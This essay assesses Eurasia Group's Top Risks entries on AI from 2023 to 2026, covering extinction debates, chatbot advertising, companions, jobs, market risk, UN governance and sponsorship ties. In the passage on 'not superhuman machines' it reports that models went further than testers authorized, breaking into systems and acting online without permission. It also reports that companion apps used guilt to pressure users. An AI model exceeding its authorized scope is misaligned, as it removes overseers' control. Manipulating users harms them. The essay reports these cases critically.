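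The biggest surge came in September, set off by the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a post by Coxon alerted millions of people that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, lists some of the estimates: 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gunitsky, a political scientist, objects that nobody has past cases from which to calculate such odds, so the numbers reflect only personal confidence. Amodei then called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, saw the sudden agreement with that idea as a bad sign for rational decision-making.

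Gunitsky reports that China's state security minister warned that American AI threatened Chinese infrastructure. In GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called AI the "most challenging" issue facing humanity. In November he asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year. The same month, six countries and ten companies signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

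The 2024 claim was too strong, since a few contained security failures and one resignation were enough to revive attention. Calling the summer's events a major crisis would save the claim only by stretching the term to cover almost any bad news. Its pessimism about rules holds up better, because no binding international agreement has followed. Bremmer said in August that "almost nobody" is governing AI, which is much more accurate about diplomacy than about the state governments of California, New York and Illinois.

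### How commercial pressure is supposed to reach the user

In the 2026 entry, Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) argued that AI was useful but could not meet investors' expectations in the short term. Revenue would have to grow about tenfold to justify current investment and valuations. Some developers were preparing to go public in 2026 or 2027, while Chinese companies offered "good enough" models at a fraction of the price. They predicted that some companies, with no rules to stop them, would turn to advertising inside conversations, erotica, and companions designed to keep people talking.

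Bremmer and Kupchan compare this with what the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", in which a platform attracts users with a good free product, locks them in, and then makes the product worse to make more money. They think AI is more dangerous than social media because people confide in it. A companion that has learned someone's insecurities could recommend products that exploit them, and the person would not be able to tell that the advice was advertising.

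The argument assumes that consumers are the easiest source of revenue, and in 2026 they often weren't. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and programmers, said its annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. OpenAI announced in March that it would close its video app, Sora, and focus more on coding and business tools. Commercial pressure can push a company away from engagement-driven products if other customers pay better.

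### Advertising, erotica and companions

Advertising arrived quickly. In December 2025, Meta started using people's conversations with its AI to target ads. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Bremmer and Kupchan had warned that users would have "no way" to tell neutral information from paid influence, but OpenAI labelled its ads, placed them below the answers and said they did not affect what ChatGPT wrote.

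The danger they described is still plausible. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which advertisements were inserted into a chatbot's answers. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and tended to prefer the answers containing them until they learned what they were. The experiment shows what unlabelled advertising could do, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT's advertisements have harmed anyone.

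The companies differed on erotica. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer it to verified adults that December. OpenAI postponed the feature, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Elon Musk's xAI went further, and in January 2026 people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. This is the clearest harm from any of the products in the entry, although the victims were mostly the people in the pictures, not the users the entry's title refers to.

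Lawsuits and state laws constrained AI companions more than Bremmer and Kupchan expected, although the federal government had set no guardrails. Character.AI, a leading companion company, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after families sued it over teenagers' suicides. It agreed to settle several of those cases in January 2026. A California law on companion chatbots took effect the same month, requiring operators to respond to suicidal users and remind minors to take breaks.

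### Evidence on loneliness and thinking

A chart in the 2026 report, headed "teens are all in", shows that 42% of American high-school students said they or their friends used AI for mental health support. The words "or their friends" matter a great deal. Early in 2026 the Pew Research Center found that only 12% of American teenagers had themselves used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. If a share *p* of teenagers does so, and each student knows the habits of *k* friends, then the share who can say "I or a friend" is

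1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1)

With *p* = 0.12 and *k* = 3, this comes to 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%. The formula treats friends as a random sample, which they are not. Both surveys could be right, and the chart would still lead most readers to overestimate how many teenagers do this.

Research on chatbots and loneliness is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and socialized less by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, at least for a short time. In a separate study, De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion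 apps responded to users' goodbyes with guilt or other emotional pressure more than a third of the time, which supports the suspicion about design in the 2026 entry.

One good experiment supports the claim about thinking. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems, then scored 17% worse than the others on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, so the product's design mattered more than whether students used AI.

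Bremmer and Kupchan also cited falling literacy and numeracy scores across the West. The best-known decline is in the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds. AI can hardly have caused that decline, because nearly all the students took the 2022 tests before ChatGPT existed.

### Firms, jobs and the bubble

Eurasia Group's figure of about 10% of American firms using AI came from a Census Bureau question that covered only the production of goods and services. Late in 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Much of the increase came from the change in wording, and most firms were not yet using AI under either version.

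The forecast that mass job losses were not imminent has held so far. Using American payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

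In their box "Bubble trouble", Bremmer and Kupchan described what a market crash might do, while stating directly that they were not predicting one. A fall like that of 2000 could cut American household wealth by 8%, or about $14 trillion of a total of roughly $180 trillion. If people spend three cents less for every dollar of wealth they lose, a common rule of thumb, spending would drop by some $430 billion, or about 1.4% of GDP. That could plausibly cause a recession in a weak year. Bremmer and Kupchan expected any such recession to be mild, without a banking crisis like that of 2008.

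The boom was still going in autumn 2026. By late October, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to Bloomberg, although the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. The report had forecast that cumulative AI investment would pass $3 trillion only by 2030. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they brought in. On 26 October, Anthropic filed to go public, a step the entry had implied some developer would take.

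In February, investors sold shares in software companies because they feared that AI agents would replace those companies' products sooner than expected. This led to one of the year's sharpest AI-related falls. In the report, Bremmer and Kupchan had thought investors might panic for the opposite reason, if disruption came more slowly than expected.

### China's limits on companions

Bremmer and Kupchan held up China as proof that governments had a choice, and it was a fair example. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that would require operators to remind users to pause after two hours and to step in when someone showed signs of dependence. Final rules followed in April 2026. But China has restricted human-like chatbots, not banned them. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that earned about a third of its revenue from companion apps in the first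 nine months of 2025, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### "Not superhuman machines"

The 2026 entry's boldest claim is that "the threat is not superhuman machines" but a decline in people's ability to think, feel and socialize. Much of what happened that year contradicted this. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model, though nobody was defending the network. Eurasia Group had warned of a breakout in 2025 but shifted its focus a year later, seven months before the first serious incidents.

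Bremmer's public comments changed during the autumn but still centred on people. On 14 September, Bremmer (2026) argued in *The AI risks being ignored* that the risks dominating the headlines might be the wrong ones to worry about. A column titled *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* followed two days later. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) stated the position most clearly, arguing that AI "probably isn't going to end the world on its own" but may make it easier for humans to cause a catastrophe they cannot control. He made a similar argument at the UN General Assembly, in GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026).

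This is a much graver danger than advertising or harm to lonely teenagers, and the January entry hardly mentions it. The entry also leaves out what happened in the summer. Nobody at Anthropic or the UK institute wanted Claude to break into real systems or act without permission online. The testers set a task and the model went further than they had authorized, so this kind of failure can happen without a malicious user or a model with its own plans.

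On 28 September, Bremmer's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) repeated the 2025 forecast, saying that the United States and China seemed to be heading for confrontation over AI. In October, his *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026) returned to the question of who bears the harm from AI and discussed Altman's comment that the public must accept some of it because the benefits are greater.

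By 30 November, Bremmer was treating machines that outperform people at intellectual tasks as something to prepare for. In *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, Bremmer (2026) asked how far people should integrate such tools into themselves, and what would give them status and purpose if they no longer had to work. If society ignores those questions, he warned, "we are in service to the technology". The same worry about human decline appeared in the January report, but that report had set aside the superhuman machines on which he now based it.

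## Who uses the report and what influence can be shown

Top Risks has an audience that few free consultancy reports can match, but an audience is the weakest form of influence. Having other people repeat its claims counts for a little more. The public evidence for both is good, but there is little evidence that organizations have adopted the report's way of describing AI, and almost none that it has led them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made.

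### How the report reaches its readers

Eurasia Group launches each report as a news event. On publication day in 2023, the authors gave a press conference, and Eurasia Group (2023) issued separate reports for Brazil, Canada and Japan for the first time. In 2026, the separate reports also covered Europe, and the firm scheduled a public livestream to start 90 minutes after the press conference began. It also publishes the full report in Japanese, as *2026 年世界 10 大リスク*. The report is free, although in 2024 GZERO Media asked for an email address on the download page, *What are the top geopolitical risks of 2024?*, and signed readers up for newsletters.

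Bremmer and his colleagues also present the list in person. Pi Capital's *Eurasia's Top Risks 2026* (2026) advertised a talk by both authors on launch day. The Economic Club of New York (2024) based an interview on that year's list, though the interviewer named America's internal conflict, not AI, as Bremmer's main concern. Two days later, a director of the firm presented the report to a research group at the University of Erfurt in Germany, according to the Willy Brandt School of Public Policy's *From AI governance to critical mineral supplies* (2024). The library of Fundación MAPFRE, a Spanish insurer's foundation, lists *Top Risks 2024* in its catalogue.

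Executives, students and insurers have been shown the AI entries. The number who read them is unknown because Eurasia Group does not appear to publish download figures.

### Citations and borrowed language

CBS News mentioned the report's AI entry in its headlines three years in a row, starting with *Top geopolitical risks for 2023 include Russia, "weapons of mass disruption"*. By 2026, AI was a minor item in the Axios article *Ian Bremmer*, which led with Trump's "political revolution".

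Much of the coverage comes from Bremmer himself. CBS drew on interviews he gave on its morning show, and Time's version of the 2023 list, *The Top 10 Global Risks of 2023*, carries his byline. This coverage is therefore weak evidence that several editors independently found the forecast convincing.

Trade publications brought the AI entries to risk professionals. Global Relay's *Biggest geopolitical risks for 2024 identified*, written for compliance staff, summarized "Ungoverned AI" without testing it. Post (2025) concluded in *Eurasia Group Predicts Top Geopolitical Risks for 2025*, published in the magazine Risk Management, that with federal rules unlikely, differing state laws would confuse companies that operate in several states. A compliance officer could use that warning, but could also have learned of the problem from the state laws themselves.

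The clearest case of borrowed framing is in the advertising trade press. MediaPost's *The Leading Exporter Of Weapons Of Mass Disruption* borrowed its title from the 2023 report and argued that advertisers, who are MediaPost's own readers, had helped to fund the technologies in question. Eurasia Group had not singled them out. Within a week of the report's publication, the columnist also wrote that AI had already passed the Turing test, citing Bremmer, who had only forecast that it would do so in 2023.

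Eurasia Group also changes the framing. The 2026 AI entry is about harm to users, but Eurasia Group's *Implications for Europe* (2026) mostly treats AI as a competitiveness problem, with European technology firms falling further behind American and Chinese ones. It says policymakers will need to improve regulation while simplifying it, an uncontroversial recommendation that is difficult to act on.

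### Whether anyone decided differently

There is no well-known case of a company, parliament or central bank changing a decision because of an AI entry. KPMG built its own analysis on the 2022 list, which came out before generative AI had an entry. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the AI entries have no influence, because Eurasia Group gives its paid advice in private and boards rarely publish their papers.

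A citation in a board paper would not prove that the report influenced a decision either. Suppose an insurer began screening for cloned voices in February 2024. Its managers might have read "Ungoverned AI" in January or seen recent news of the $25 million video-call fraud in Hong Kong. Crediting Top Risks would require minutes or an interview showing what the insurer would have done without it.

### Bremmer at the United Nations

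Bremmer has had more visible access to policymaking than the report has. In the 2024 entry, Eurasia Group disclosed that he sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts that António Guterres had set up in October 2023. Pi Capital describes him as the body's rapporteur.

Two months before that appointment, Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, had published a plan in Foreign Affairs for governing AI. They wanted governments to treat AI somewhat like global finance, by finding threats to the stability of the whole system before they cause damage. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer lists the three institutions they considered the minimum.

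| Proposal in 2023 | Purpose | Closest UN body by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence | Establish facts and advise governments on risks | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| A mechanism like arms control | Prevent an all-out AI race between governments | None |
| Geotechnology Stability Board | Manage the disruption that AI causes | None |

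The advisory body published its final report in September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the body's members warned against relying on market forces and a "fragmented patchwork" of government action. They recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025.

The UN scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported that governments, companies and civil society groups were due to meet in Geneva the following week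 for the first Global Dialogue on AI. By November, new co-chairs were planning the second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

So the UN created something close to the mildest of the three proposals, a panel that supplies evidence but cannot restrain a government or a company. Even its authority as a source of evidence is not secure, because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues, it must satisfy governments without letting them influence its science. In its 2024 entry, Eurasia Group called such a panel a "useful first step" that would not fix AI's safety risks, just as the UN's climate panel had not fixed climate change.

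Bremmer deserves only a small share of the credit for the panel. In 2018, France and Canada had already proposed an international AI panel modeled on the climate panel. Bremmer was also one of 39 advisers, and the UN's member states then negotiated over their ideas. The case for crediting Top Risks is even weaker. The 2024 entry appeared after Bremmer had joined the advisory body, so it cannot explain why he was invited. The 2023 entry might have helped him get the invitation, but no public evidence shows that it did.

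Eurasia Group does not clearly separate Bremmer's work from its own. Its *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023) presents the Foreign Affairs article as part of the firm's own work. A year and a half later, the firm's *AI Unbound* counted the UN's efforts among the notable AI governance initiatives of 2024, so Bremmer was partly assessing his own work.

### How far ahead of the curve

Political leaders in many governments were already thinking about AI before Top Risks 2023 came out, which weakens Bremmer's claim to have been "furthest ahead of the curve" that year. In 2019, Texas banned deceptive deepfake videos in the period shortly before elections. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU's member states agreed their position on it in December 2022. That month China also published rules requiring labels on much AI-generated media, and the rules took effect a week after Top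 Risks came out.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, also warned of fake video and automated, personalized disinformation, almost five years before Eurasia Group did.

Bremmer wrote in August 2023 that no world leader he met had raised AI a year before and that now every one did. He may still be right about presidents and prime ministers, who often leave work on AI to officials. But this is his recollection of private conversations, and ChatGPT is a much more likely cause of the change than Top Risks. He also used the report's AI entry to press the subject on an audience of officials. In *AI is a 'weapon of mass disruption', Ian Bremmer warns*, Warner reports an interview at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2023 in which Bremmer predicted that lawmakers would act only after a crisis.

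Eurasia Group put generative AI third on a general list of political risks for executives at least a year before anything similar appeared in other rankings.

### AI in the surveys

For its Global Risks Report, the World Economic Forum asks experts and leaders how severe various risks will be over the next two and ten years. The insurer Allianz asks risk managers and other specialists to name the biggest business risks for the coming year. Both are surveys, while Top Risks is the judgement of one firm.

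| Year | Top Risks | World Economic Forum, two years | World Economic Forum, ten years | Allianz Risk Barometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | Outside top ten | Outside top ten | Outside top ten |
| 2024 | 4 | 29 | 6 | Outside top ten |
| 2025 | 8 | 31 | 6 | 10 |
| 2026 | 8 | 30 | 5 | 2 |

The categories are not identical. The Forum's 2023 category was "frontier technologies", and Allianz counted AI under "new technologies" until 2026.

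Much of the apparent disagreement between the Forum's two-year ranks and Eurasia Group's comes from how they label risks. The Forum lists misinformation and disinformation separately, and its respondents ranked that risk first over two years in both 2024 and 2025. They ranked it second in 2026, according to SUFE's *Global Risks Report 2026*, a summary from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. In January 2023 it was outside the top ten, so Eurasia Group was about a year ahead of the Forum's respondents on the danger described in its first AI entry. Being earlier doesn't show that Eurasia Group was right, and the 2024 elections provided less evidence of the danger than both lists had led readers to expect.

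AI rose from tenth to second in Allianz's 2026 ranking but stayed eighth on Eurasia Group's Top Risks list. Businesses may have been starting to recognize a risk that Bremmer and Kupchan already took for granted. Or Allianz's respondents may have been thinking of lawsuits and failed projects, which a list of political risks would leave out.

Readers of a survey can see how opinion was divided. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025), 23% of respondents chose armed conflict between or within states as the top risk for 2025, making it the most common answer. But respondents may name whatever has been in the news. A small team can name a risk sooner, as Eurasia Group did in 2023, but its readers have to trust a few people's judgement.

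### Vague warnings and expert forecasts

The lack of probabilities, which rules out a Brier score, also makes the report harder for a business to use. A precaution pays for itself if it costs less than

*p* × *L* × *r*

where *p* is the chance of the loss, *L* its size and *r* the share that the precaution would prevent. Take a possible $25 million fraud and a training program that would prevent half of it. If the chance of the fraud is 2%, the program is worth up to $250,000. If it is 20%, the program is worth up to $2.5 million. A warning that AI "will" disrupt companies does not help a manager to choose between those budgets.

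Vague words also make forecasts less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into broad categories like those analysts express in words. Rounding reduced accuracy, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell the most.

The best-known evidence on expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which followed 284 experts for about two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, and those most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate. Tetlock did not assess Top Risks, and his experts answered set questions, while Bremmer and Kupchan choose their own. His study is a reason to ask for their record before trusting them, but it isn't direct evidence of how accurate they have been.

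Bremmer and Kupchan respond that the report's purpose is not prediction. This has some merit, because a list that leads a board to discuss cloned voices may be useful even if no fraud follows that year. But Gunitsky objects to putting odds on human extinction because there are no past cases, and that objection does not justify the report's lack of probabilities. Elections, new laws and product releases happen every year, and forecasters in tournaments routinely assign probabilities to such events and learn from the results.

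### Technology money and the claim of independence

Eurasia Group sells advice about risk, which gives it a reason to describe the world as dangerous. In its press releases for the 2023 and 2026 reports, the firm says it is committed to analysis free of "the influence of private interests", but it does not explain in either release how it protects that independence.

Its media company takes money from a leading AI company. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, sponsors GZERO's series of live discussions, as GZERO Media's *Global Stage* openly states. The sponsored events have often fallen close to the AI entries in both timing and subject:

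- In January 2023, the month of the first AI entry, GZERO and Microsoft hosted a discussion of AI's risks and rewards at Davos, which GZERO Media's *AI at the tipping point* describes.
- Ten days after "Ungoverned AI" came out in 2024, GZERO Media's *Making AI Work for the World* (2024) brought together Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the UN's technology envoy and a member of the European Parliament.
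- That September, while the UN General Assembly was meeting, GZERO Media put Bremmer on a panel with an executive from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi in which Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion.

In November 2025 Eurasia Group co-presented an AI summit in Abu Dhabi with G42, Microsoft and a foundation for responsible AI, according to GZERO Media's *Bringing AI Technology, Trust, and Talent to the World* (2025). Two months later it published a Top Risks entry accusing leading AI companies of preparing to exploit their users. Suleyman, Bremmer's co-author, had left Inflection in March 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI business.

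None of this shows that Microsoft or G42 influenced a ranking. All four AI entries criticize technology companies or call for tighter control of them, which is not what one would expect a sponsor to want. Outsiders could not see a subtler influence, such as leaving out a particular company or placing AI eighth instead of fifth. Checking for influence would be easier if Eurasia Group published how much it receives from technology companies, which it does not appear to do.
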